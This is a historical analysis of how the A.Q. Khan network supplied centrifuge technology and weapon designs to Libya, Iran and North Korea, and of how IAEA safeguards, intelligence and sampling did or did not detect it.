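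The Khan network sold what governments had refused to sell. In *Case Study* (2005), the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction called the network "one-stop shopping" for a state that wanted centrifuges, weapon information or introductions to suppliers. Libya bought all of this while under nuclear safeguards. It had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980.

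### Two ledgers

From then on Libya ran an undeclared nuclear programme alongside the one it reported. The IAEA worked out what the undeclared programme had involved after Libya disclosed it in December 2003. Its main findings are in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), issued that May, in companion reports from February and August of the same year, and in a final overview from 2008. These reports use the names L-1 and L-2 for Libya's versions of the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges.

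| | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | A 10 MW research reactor and a 100-watt critical assembly (a very low-power reactor for experiments), both at Tajura | A pilot centrifuge hall and a uranium conversion plant in modules |
| Uranium | About 20 kg of uranium-235 in fuel; ore concentrate containing 1,000 tonnes of uranium | About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, imported in 2000 and 2001, and small amounts of other compounds |
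| Centrifuges | None | 20 assembled L-1 machines and parts for 200 more (1997); two L-2 machines (2000) and an order for 10,000 more |
| Designs | None | Centrifuge drawings; nuclear weapon documents, received in late 2001 or early 2002 |

The fuel in the declared column was less than one significant quantity, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235.

20 kg ÷ 25 kg = 0.8

Even if Libya had removed every fuel element from Tajura, it would have been 5 kg short of the amount that inspectors plan to detect, and it did not need to remove any. The reactor was also using very little of its fuel. Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) cites an IAEA report that the reactor ran for 20 hours a week during only 14 weeks of 2002, which at full power would consume about 0.15 kg of uranium-235.

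Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that Libya started 2002 with exactly 20 kg, received no new fuel and recorded the 0.15 kg as used up. A careful inventory at the end of the year would find 19.85 kg, and the material unaccounted for would be:

MUF = (20 + 0 − 0.15) − 19.85 = 0 kg

Around the beginning of that year, Libya received plans for a nuclear weapon. In December, L-2 centrifuge parts began arriving in large quantities. Neither event changed any term in the material balance equation. Libya should have included the uranium hexafluoride in its nuclear material accounts, but left it out.

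The ore was a much larger holding. A thousand tonnes of natural uranium is 100 significant quantities by weight, though in that form it can't be used in a bomb or even in a centrifuge. Libya seems to have kept honest records of its ore. According to the August instalment of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), inspectors counted all 6,367 drums in July 2004, tested 160 at random for natural uranium and weighed another 23, and the results all matched what Libya had told them.

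Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate, which contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium. It reported 1,000 tonnes of that uranium, and the other 587 arrived before its safeguards agreement took effect, when it had no duty to report them. NTI says that Libya failed to declare 1,263 tonnes of ore, but this figure comes from subtracting the 1,000 tonnes of reported uranium from the total weight of the concentrate.

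### Secret work at a declared site

Libya did some of its undeclared work at Tajura, the one place in the country that inspectors had good reason to know. Between 1984 and 1990 it made several dozen uranium targets, each containing only grams of material, and irradiated them in the declared reactor. It then dissolved some of them in hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) and separated a very small amount of plutonium from at least two. Scientists at the same centre practised converting ore concentrate into other uranium compounds. These experiments used less than 40 kg of the 2,263 tonnes in store, or about 0.002%, which was too little for inspectors to detect by weighing drums.

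The IAEA had argued in 1983 that inspectors who knew a plant would report any undeclared material they found. Inspectors at Tajura evidently did not find the undeclared material there, and gram quantities in a side laboratory are easy to miss.

The agency had also relied on comparing exporting and importing states' reports of the same shipment. In 1985 Libya sent the Soviet Union about 100 kg of ore concentrate and received 56 kg of uranium in return, most of it as hexafluoride. NTI states that neither government reported Libya's export, so the agency had no reports of it to compare. The quantities were trivial, and carelessness may explain the omission as well as collusion does. For a purchase in 2002, someone labelled bottles of uranium compounds as non-nuclear chemicals.

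Designs were even easier to hide. In the second half of the 1980s, an intermediary outside the Khan network supplied Libya with two boxes of microfiches. They included plans for a small reprocessing plant that would have recovered about 10 kg of plutonium a year, more than the 8 kg the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The agency later interviewed some of the engineers who had worked on the drawings. They had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they hadn't known who the client was. Inspectors gained access to the microfiches in December 2006, three years after Libya had promised to disclose everything. The plans lacked some of the most sensitive parts, and the agency found no sign that Libya had started building the plant.

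The finding against Libya shows how little of what it bought fell under safeguards. In March 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Libya in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the United Nations Security Council "for information purposes only", because Libya was cooperating. *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004) passed on the resolution. The IAEA had identified seven failures. Four concerned nuclear material that Libya had imported, processed or irradiated without reporting it, and three concerned design information for places that would handle such material, including the pilot centrifuge hall. The seven did not include ordering 10,000 centrifuges or acquiring plans for a bomb. The Board noted the plans "with concern" in the preamble to its resolution, but based its finding of non-compliance on the safeguards agreement.

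### What the intelligence services knew

The IAEA acknowledged in February 2004 that it had seen hints of a Libyan programme in open sources, but said it had "no actionable information". One clue had come directly from Libya, which in 1982 asked the agency's technical cooperation department for help in producing uranium fluorides, the family of compounds that includes the gas used in enrichment centrifuges. The department declined, though in 1985 it provided a small training project in fluoride chemistry. Libya was openly trying to buy nuclear power stations at the time, so the request would have had an innocent explanation.

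American and British intelligence had much better information. According to the commission, they had evidence by 2000 that the Khan network was sending centrifuge technology to Libya, and they later learned that it had also supplied a weapon design. How they found out remains largely classified. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, said that American spies had penetrated the network through several years of operations and had identified its front companies, finances and factories on three continents.

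Very few people knew about this. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) draws on interviews with nine former officials and on Tenet's memoir, in which Tenet recalled often briefing only the president on Khan. Tenet also described the dilemma of having such a source. If the CIA acted on the first piece of evidence, it might remove the top of the network but leave lower parts from which it could regrow. If it waited, the sales would continue.

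The CIA waited and, according to Tobey, watched Khan so closely that he could pose little danger. That is hard to accept, because between September 2000 and the end of 2002 Libya received two L-2 centrifuges, all the hexafluoride it got from the network, a precision machine workshop, the weapon documents and the first large consignments of L-2 parts. The agencies may not have known about every delivery in time to stop it, but if they did, they let Libya receive what it had ordered.

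In 1983 the IAEA had expected national intelligence services to spot any significant secret facility and, if necessary, tell its Board. They spotted Libya's programme, but there is no sign that they gave the agency any usable information before Libya confessed. Secrecy probably explains most of this, since Tenet did not even tell the American secretary of state about the opening with Libya until September 2003. Libya itself briefed the IAEA's director general on 20 December, the day after it publicly announced that it was giving up the programme.

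### The BBC China

In autumn 2003 the CIA learned that Khan's network had put centrifuge parts on the BBC China, a German ship bound for Libya. Stopping the ship would warn Khan that his operation had been exposed, so the Americans first went to Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. In New York on 25 September, Tenet showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets.

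The BBC China docked at the Italian port of Taranto on 3 October, with the consent of Germany and Italy. Officials there removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, listed on the cargo manifest as "used machine parts".

The searchers missed another container of L-2 components, which stayed with the cargo and reached Libya in March 2004, about three months after the country had renounced its programme. The IAEA knows about it because Libya reported its arrival. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* (2004) contrasted this lapse with the Bush administration's use of the seizure as proof of how well Western intelligence had performed. The intelligence was very good, but even though the searchers knew which ship to stop and roughly what was on board, they missed a 40-foot steel container. A customs officer without a tip-off would have had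 far less chance of finding it.

American officials also disagreed about what deserved the credit. The administration pointed to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new arrangement among governments to stop illicit shipments. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks with Libya, said the initiative was the reason they could bring the ship into harbour. Tobey thinks the ship would almost certainly have been stopped anyway, though less easily. That seems about right, since the decisive information came from spies.

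### The secret talks

Libya approached the West well before anyone stopped the ship. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service. They wanted to "clear the air" about weapons of mass destruction. The message came through a channel that the intelligence services had set up to deal with the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in 1988.

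In April Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, and suggested that it might give up its programmes, but he said nothing about verification. Meetings in May and August made no progress on that question. In September Gaddafi himself met Kappes. He said he wanted to "clean the file", but became agitated when inspections were mentioned and would say only that technical experts might make "visits".

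On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the BBC China. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks started. They then agreed to a visit by American and British experts, who stayed from 19 to 29 October and left convinced that Libya was still hiding things, particularly about its nuclear work. Kappes and his British counterpart confronted the Libyans with more evidence in late November. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted to a nuclear weapons programme, the hexafluoride purchases and the weapon documents from Khan.

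Libya still did not want to mention banned weapons in public. The draft statement it brought to a meeting in London on 16 December left them out, and it took six hours to agree on something more specific. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December. The following day Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would eliminate its programmes, and Gaddafi endorsed the announcement in writing.

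### Why Libya gave up

The commission called the seizure a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes. The timing partly supports this, since Libya had conceded nothing on verification in six months of talks, then agreed to the first visit soon after hearing that Italy had the parts. But the commission based its finding on an interview with CIA officials, who had a strong motive to judge a CIA operation favourably.

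Others in the American government gave more credit to the threat of force. The Washington Times (2004) quoted Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that Gaddafi decided to come clean once President Bush had made clear how much danger Gaddafi was in. An American negotiator at the London meeting sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein three days earlier weighed heavily on the Libyans. The capture may have helped with the wording of the statement, but it cannot explain the admissions, because the second technical visit had ended the day before Saddam was caught.

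The case for diplomacy starts from the fact that Libya made its offer more than six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain why it began talking. NTI reports secret contacts with the United States about terrorism and weapons as early as 1999. Around that time, US government political analysts predicted that giving up his weapons programmes would be a natural step for Gaddafi, because he was trying to restore relations with the West. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy for the success in Libya and rejected the idea that the Iraq war had brought it about. The scholarly chapter *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that no bargain was possible until Washington stopped trying to overthrow Gaddafi.

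But diplomacy alone does not easily explain why Libya was still taking delivery of centrifuge parts while it negotiated in the summer of 2003. Libya may have hoped to trade away part of the programme and keep the rest, or its negotiators and buyers may not have known about each other, as it claimed. Either way, the wish to end sanctions probably brought Libya into the talks, while the seizure and the evidence from inside the network made a partial confession much harder to sustain. Saif Gaddafi later said it also helped that the Americans kept the seizure quiet, which persuaded his father that they did not mean to humiliate him.

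There is also a less flattering possibility, which the commission mentions: Gaddafi may have given the programme up partly because it was not working.

### How close Libya was

To make a bomb from what it had, Libya needed to turn uranium ore into hexafluoride gas, enrich the gas and build a weapon from the enriched uranium. It had serious problems at each step.

It had plenty of ore and no way of turning it into gas. The conversion plant, which a Japanese company had supplied in modules in the 1980s, came without instructions and without the equipment for making hexafluoride. Libya assembled part of it, tested it without uranium and never ran it. So it depended on imported gas, and a simple balance shows how much it would have needed. If an enrichment plant turns natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) into weapon-grade uranium (90%) and leaves 0.3% in the waste, each kilogram of product requires:

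(90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 218 kg of natural uranium

A significant quantity is about 28 kg of such product, which takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, or 9 tonnes of hexafluoride, to make. The IAEA puts Libya's stock of hexafluoride at about 2 tonnes, though the contents it lists for the three cylinders add up to only 1.65. All the uranium-235 in 2 tonnes of hexafluoride weighs less than 10 kg, and no plant recovers all of it, so NTI's claim that the gas could have yielded one weapon could be true only of a bomb that used unusually little uranium. The 20 tonnes that Libya first discussed with the network would have been enough for two significant quantities. In 1995 Libyan scientists had also asked for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes a year at home, but the government never bought it.

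Libya had not begun enriching uranium. It got a single L-1 centrifuge to run in October 2000 and then started installing cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas a little further. It planned cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, 92 in all, but only 20 machines had arrived ready-made. Parts for another 200 came from the main supplier country without rotors or magnets. In April 2002 Libya moved everything to another site for security. The IAEA's 2008 overview says none of the cascades was complete by then, whereas NTI says the nine-machine one was. The difference hardly matters because nine machines of this type could not make a useful amount of enriched uranium, and Libya says it never put uranium into them.

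The programme looked frightening because Libya had ordered 10,000 L-2 centrifuges. It had received many thousands of parts for them, but no rotating parts. The rotor, the tube that spins the gas, is the hardest component to make because it has to turn at enormous speed without breaking. Inspectors who examined the L-2 parts in January 2004 found them still in unopened boxes.

Libya may have intended to make the rotors itself. The American and British team that dismantled the programme shipped out 38 tons of maraging steel, the alloy that L-2 rotors require, and flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes. But the network's South African workshop had already tried and failed to make these rotors, and Libya's technicians seem unlikely to have done better. Although they had taken courses abroad in machining, welding and quality control, Libya said nobody had given them practical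 training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

Libya told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon documents and would have had to go back to the supplier for help. In May 2004 the IAEA found it "surprising" that a country spending so much on enrichment had not checked whether its bomb plans were any good. Four years later, after visiting Libya's institutes and workshops, the agency accepted the explanation. It was less comfortable with Libya's assurance that it had never held any other weapon documents, which the agency considered practically impossible to prove or disprove.

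Much of this account relies on what Libya chose to disclose. The IAEA described much of Libya's stated history as "not inconsistent" with its findings, rather than "consistent" with them, and used the same weaker wording in its overall verdict on the nuclear programme. The phrase means that the agency has no credible evidence against a claim but not enough to confirm it. Gaddafi also withheld some weapons while disclosing others. After his fall in 2011, the new government found several hundred chemical munitions that he had never declared. But the inspectors also had unopened crates, payment records and interviews with the suppliers, which all point to a programme in its early stages.

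American intelligence agencies had thought Libya was much further along than it was. In 1999 they officially estimated that Libya could have a weapon by 2015 at the earliest. Two years later, after reports of new purchases, they moved that date to 2007, assuming foreign help would continue. In 2004 they acknowledged that 2007 had been unrealistic. The commission concluded that analysts had confused buying equipment with being able to use it, partly because most of their intelligence was about purchases.

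*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes three decades of repeated failure in Libya. The announcement of her seminar in the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* states that "Libya did not come close." Braut-Hegghammer attributes the failure to the state itself, arguing that dictators who have severely weakened their own institutions lack the capacity to manage a nuclear programme, even one that relies heavily on foreign help.

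That is a persuasive account of the twenty years Libya had already wasted, but it gives less reason to think Libya would have kept failing. The network was still delivering in October 2003, and one of its workshops had built the gas-handling equipment for the L-2 plant, which Libyan engineers had travelled to South Africa to study. Libya also had money, ore and a supplier willing to give advice. It was probably many years from a bomb, and might never have built one, but inspectors checking the fuel at Tajura could not have told whether it was getting closer.

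## Iran and North Korea: bought designs turned into domestic production

Iran and North Korea copied what they bought from the Khan network to build their own centrifuges, while IAEA inspectors were visiting their declared nuclear sites. Iran started with a set of drawings and the parts of one or two dismantled machines. Twenty years later it was feeding uranium into almost 3,000 centrifuges that it had built itself. North Korea seems to have received about two dozen machines, and in 2010 it showed visitors a hall that it said held 2,000. Libya, by contrast, ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the network and never enriched any uranium.

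### The 1987 offer

Iran accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1974, when it was planning a large nuclear power industry with Western help. Its contracts with Western suppliers, worth about $10 billion, came to nothing after the 1979 revolution. In the mid-1980s Iran approached suppliers in Western Europe, Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union, but the only fuel-cycle technology it managed to buy was Chinese technology for converting uranium. Iran told the IAEA in 2007 that it had then decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. Inspectors obtained a letter of 28 February 1987 in which the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed it five days later.

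The only record of the network's offer that year is one handwritten page without names, dates or signatures, which Iran showed to inspectors in January 2005. It lists:

- a dismantled sample centrifuge, with drawings and manufacturing specifications
- drawings, specifications and calculations for a "complete plant"
- materials for 2,000 centrifuges
- supporting equipment, including electric drives and a full set of workshop machinery
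- equipment for turning uranium back into metal and casting it

*1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis, 2005) cites a Washington Post account of the meeting behind the offer. Three Iranian officials met in Dubai with Mohamed Farouq, a Sri Lankan businessman, and Heinz Mebus, a German.

Iran said it took only the drawings and some parts of one or two machines from the network, and bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers. The IAEA eventually judged this consistent with its interviews and the purchasing records it had collected. This evidence supports Iran's account of the hardware reasonably well, but it supports Iran's account of the documents it took less well, because documents are easier to hide.

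The drawings were probably more useful to Iran than the parts. The IAEA's November 2005 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes papers covering the manufacture, assembly and performance of the P-1 centrifuge. One drawing showed six cascades of 168 machines in the same hall as a small plant of 2,000 centrifuges. Iran later used cascades of 164 machines in part of its plant at Natanz. The resemblance makes it hard to believe that Iran designed the layout from scratch, though it does not prove that Iran worked from that drawing.

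The network also supplied a 15-page document about turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres, a form used in nuclear weapons. Iran said it had never asked for the document. That may be true, since the network had commercial reasons to include weapon information with its centrifuges, but Iran would have denied asking either way. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had used the document. Inspectors received a copy in November 2007, twenty years after Iran did.

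### Learning to build the machine

Iran said that only three researchers worked on the programme in its first six years, from 1987 to 1993, studying how centrifuges behave and trying to make the components domestically. Iran also said they had no contact with the network in that period, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this.

The two sides began dealing again in 1993. According to Iran, the network approached a company that bought computers for the state planning organisation, and the company's superiors passed the offer on to the atomic energy organisation. Members of the network gave a different account, and the IAEA could not confirm who had approached whom first. The network offered another set of P-1 documents and components for 500 centrifuges. Most of the goods had been meant for Libya.

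Iran provided shipping papers for four consignments in 1994 and 1995, but they didn't specify what was in the containers. According to the IAEA's *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005), Iran said that no detailed list existed because of the nature of the goods and the deal. According to the papers, the first delivery was in January 1994, nine months before the date Iran had given for its officials' first meeting with the middlemen. Iran then checked an official's passport and found two earlier trips.

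Many of the parts were bad. Iran said it met the middlemen up to ten times between 1996 and 1999, largely to complain about the quality and ask for technical help. Albright and Hinderstein count 13 official meetings from 1994 to 1999, also based on Iranian information. At a 1996 meeting in Dubai, the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for a better centrifuge, the P-2, as compensation for the bad parts.

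Iran got its P-1 centrifuges to work at the end of the 1990s and chose Natanz, in central Iran, for a full-scale enrichment plant. It still bought special steel, high-strength aluminium and vacuum equipment abroad, but its own workshops, most of them belonging to military industries, now made centrifuge components. By November 2003 Iran had assembled about 800 centrifuges from these components, and it assembled about 120 more by mid-January 2004.

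Iran handled the P-2 in much the same way. The drawings called for a rotor of maraging steel with bellows, which are thin flexible joints. The contractor thought Iran could not make them, so he switched to a shorter rotor of carbon composite and built seven to test. Libya, by contrast, was still waiting for its steel rotors when it gave up its program.

Iran maintained that nobody had worked on the P-2 before 2002. Inspectors doubted this for years, partly because the contractor had modified the design so soon after he supposedly first saw it. By late 2007 they had found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts during the gap, and they concluded that Iran's account of the declared work was consistent with their findings.

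### What routine inspections missed

Throughout these years the IAEA inspected Iran's declared sites, including a research reactor in Tehran and laboratories at Isfahan, but much of the secret work took place elsewhere. Iran tested its centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, an undeclared workshop in Tehran.

Some of the undeclared work took place at declared sites. The September 2005 report records that Iran made uranium targets at Isfahan, irradiated them in the Tehran reactor and separated plutonium from some of them without telling the inspectors. Libya had done almost the same thing at Tajura.

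Iran had also imported natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, including three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. When inspectors examined the cylinders, 1.9 kg of the gas was missing from two of them. Iran blamed a leak, which the IAEA did not find technically credible. Iran later admitted it had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

The missing gas contained about 1.3 kg of uranium. A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so the loss was:

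1.3 kg ÷ 10,000 kg ≈ 0.00013

That is about 1/7,700 of the amount inspectors normally plan to detect. They noticed it because they had a small container to examine and a reason to be suspicious. Material accountancy can be extremely sensitive in those conditions, but Iran had not reported the import, so the cylinders were missing from the accounts for more than a decade.

Building Natanz didn't by itself break the rules that applied to Iran. Most states had agreed in the 1990s to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Iran kept the older rule until February 2003, so it could legally build Natanz without reporting it until 180 days before uranium was due to arrive. The secret tests at Kalaye did break the rules because they used uranium.

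The IAEA's summary of Iran's failures lists unreported material, undeclared places that handled it, missing design information and extensive concealment. It does not include Iran's purchases of centrifuge drawings in 1987 and 1996. In September 2005 the agency said it had accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material but could not rule out undeclared material or activities.

### How Natanz came to light

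In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The United States publicly confirmed this in December, according to the Arms Control Association. Albright and Hinderstein report that Western intelligence services had signs by the late 1990s that Khan was helping Iran with centrifuges. But it was the exiles' announcement that led the IAEA to press Iran about Natanz.

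The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003. Inspectors found a pilot plant designed for about 1,000 centrifuges and, beside it, underground halls meant for more than 50,000. The site became public fifteen and a half years after the first known transfer, and inspectors first visited it about sixteen years after that transfer.

Iran initially said that it had developed and tested its centrifuges without using any uranium. Inspectors wanted to check this by taking samples at the Kalaye workshop, but Iran refused to let them in until that August. Although Iran had by then made what the IAEA called "considerable modification" to the site, as the Arms Control Association reported, the changes did not remove the evidence.

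### What the particles showed

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface such as a pipe, a floor or a machine, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Analysts search the dust for uranium particles and use a mass spectrometer to measure the share of uranium-235 in them. Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, and traces of it escape, react with moisture in the air and settle on nearby surfaces. These traces are very hard to clean up completely.

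A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs only a few trillionths of a gram, but a laboratory can measure its enrichment. If a country says it has never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%, even one particle enriched to 50% needs an explanation. However, the enrichment level alone does not show whether the country made the particle or bought a second-hand machine that already had the particle on it.

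Inspectors ran into this problem in Iran. In August 2003, the IAEA reported that samples from the pilot plant at Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Samples from Kalaye later contained both low-enriched and highly enriched particles. Iran replied that the traces had come in on imported equipment (PBS, 2003). But Iran could clear itself of making highly enriched uranium only by confirming that a foreign supplier had sold it used enrichment equipment.

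The explanation did not fit everything. The February 2004 report set out three discrepancies:

- Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. If all the contamination had come from the imports, the two sets should have looked more alike.
- The mixture of particles at Kalaye differed from the mixture at Natanz, although Iran gave the same explanation for both.
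- Almost all the particles enriched to 36% came from one room at Kalaye, and there seemed to be more than a trace of the material there. Imported parts had hardly any. Certain research reactors outside Iran use uranium of this kind.

To settle the question, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier's machines. In May 2005 another member state, widely reported to be Pakistan, handed over some centrifuge components. Analysts finished testing them in August and concluded that, on balance, the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. They could not firmly establish the origin of all the particles, especially the low-enriched ones. Swipes from the place where the network had stored centrifuge parts before shipping them to Iran showed no nuclear material.

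Sampling showed that Iran's declaration was incomplete and helped to confirm where the equipment had come from. Both findings came after someone else had pointed the inspectors to the buildings.

Iran said it had tested its P-2 rotors without uranium, and samples from the equipment supported this, so swipes did not help inspectors find the P-2 work. In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA a declaration that it said covered the full scope of its nuclear activities, but the declaration left out the P-2. Inspectors came to suspect that Iran had P-2 drawings after talking to former officials and doing verification work in other countries, probably including Libya, which had just disclosed its own P-2 machines. When they asked in January 2004, Iran admitted having the drawings.

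Iran first said that it had forgotten to include the P-2 in its rush to finish the declaration. The IAEA found this "difficult to comprehend", because only months earlier Iran had moved the P-2 equipment to where it was hiding its P-1 equipment. Iran then argued that it had to report such work only under the Additional Protocol, which it had not yet signed in October. This argument was much stronger, since neither the drawings nor the empty rotors contained nuclear material.

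### The frozen reactor at Yongbyon

IAEA measurements had contradicted a North Korean declaration once before. After its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it probably had more than it had declared. When the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

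The United States and North Korea ended the crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its small reactor at Yongbyon, its reprocessing and fuel plants, and two larger reactors under construction. In return it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, eventually, two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons. It would stay in the treaty but would not have to accept full inspections until much of the work on the new reactors was complete.

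The IAEA successfully monitored North Korea's plutonium production during the freeze. Its inspectors lived at Yongbyon for eight years and kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal. North Korea separated no plutonium from those rods during that time, and it never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

The inspectors had no right to look for centrifuges in the rest of the country. The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carrying out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, but nobody was verifying the ban. Laufer dates Pakistan's suspected transfers of enrichment technology to about 1997, three years into the freeze. Khan may have sent old centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some depleted uranium hexafluoride. Of these, only the hexafluoride would have belonged in North Korea's nuclear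 material accounts.

### The evidence for a North Korean purchase

The most famous evidence of North Korea's enrichment programme is also some of the weakest. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about the programme. The American delegation left convinced that Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, had acknowledged it. North Korea soon denied this, saying it had only asserted a right to possess nuclear weapons. The two sides spoke through interpreters, and no public transcript settles what Kang meant. Even a clear admission would have revealed little about how many centrifuges North Korea had.

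In his 2004 confession, Khan named North Korea as a customer. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that Khan had provided nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, along with a flow meter, special oils and coaching. Musharraf's account is more persuasive on what North Korea received than on who approved the sale, because he had a reason to put all the blame on Khan but no obvious reason to invent a sale that embarrassed Pakistan.

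North Korea's attempts to buy materials elsewhere are consistent with domestic centrifuge production. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal carrying a large cargo of strong aluminium tubing to North Korea. Laufer reports that its dimensions suited the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges. A buyer of casings in bulk presumably intends to build centrifuges, although such tubes can have other uses and this shipment never arrived.

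In 2007 North Korea gave American officials samples of aluminium tubing to show that it had bought the metal for a harmless purpose. The Washington Post reported that American scientists had found traces of enriched uranium on the samples. As in Iran, the particles might have come from contact with Pakistani equipment, in which case they would be evidence that North Korea had bought equipment but not that it had enriched uranium itself.

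North Korea kept denying it had an enrichment programme until June 2009, when it announced it would start one. That September it said its experiments had succeeded. In November 2010 it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to see the result.

Hecker described the visit in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010). From a viewing platform he saw a modern control room and more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. His hosts said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and was producing low-enriched uranium for a new power reactor. They gave its capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment capacity. They allowed no measurements, so Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. But he could recognize centrifuges when he saw them, and his account ended any serious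 argument about whether North Korea had them.

By these numbers, North Korea had moved far beyond what it bought. If 2,000 centrifuges provide 8,000 units a year, each contributes about 4. Making a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

Two dozen bought machines: 5,400 ÷ (24 × 4) ≈ 56 years

The hall at Yongbyon: 5,400 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.7 years, or about eight months

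North Korea would have had to rearrange the cascades to produce weapon-grade uranium, so the eight-month figure is theoretical. The bought machines were valuable as samples to take apart and copy, but they could not have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in any useful time.

### How far had North Korea got by 2002?

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapon-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006 that governments and independent experts disagreed about how close North Korea was to finishing such a plant, and that the break-up of the Khan network might have slowed its progress. Albright argued in 2007 that American analysts had read too much into purchases of aluminium tubes, as they had in Iraq.

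American intelligence became less certain too. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, told senators that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire materials for a production-scale programme, but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed.

The hall Hecker saw was inside a building at Yongbyon that foreign monitors had been able to visit until April 2009. North Korea said it had started work on the hall that month, which means it installed 2,000 centrifuges in about nineteen months. Hecker thought this was possible only if North Korea had spent years developing and testing centrifuges at another site. Analysts later identified a likely candidate at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in a building that dates from the early 2000s. After Hecker's visit, the sceptics may still have been right that North Korea had no working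 plant in 2002, but they had less reason to doubt that it was seriously trying to build one.

The dispute mattered because the United States acted on the intelligence. It and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, left the treaty and extracted plutonium from the fuel rods the inspectors had been monitoring. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Hecker argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that Washington gave up control of an immediate plutonium danger to confront a more distant uranium one. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, saw the enrichment programme as proof that the Agreed Framework should be ended.

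Hecker has the stronger argument on timing, since North Korea had the plutonium ready years before it had any known enrichment hall. But keeping the freeze would not have stopped the centrifuges, and the inspectors at Yongbyon had no way to find them.

### What production gives inspectors to find

| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First known or suspected transfer | 1987 | About 1997 |
| Public accusation | August 2002 | October 2002 |
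| First confirmed outside visit to a centrifuge plant | February 2003 | November 2010 |
| Years from transfer to accusation | 15 | About 5 |
| Years from transfer to visit | 16 | About 13 |

Iran and North Korea each had centrifuge technology for more than a decade before letting an outsider see the machines. The date North Korea acquired it is uncertain, however, and its visitor was an invited scientist rather than an inspector.

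Monitoring production reveals almost nothing about a country that holds only drawings and a few sample machines, because they fit in a locked room. To enrich uranium on a large scale, the country has to build halls, install electricity and cooling, order metal in bulk and bring in uranium. Satellites can photograph some of this, customs officers can intercept some of the metal, and inspectors can find uranium particles on the floor. Iran's enrichment program became much harder to hide when digging started at Natanz.

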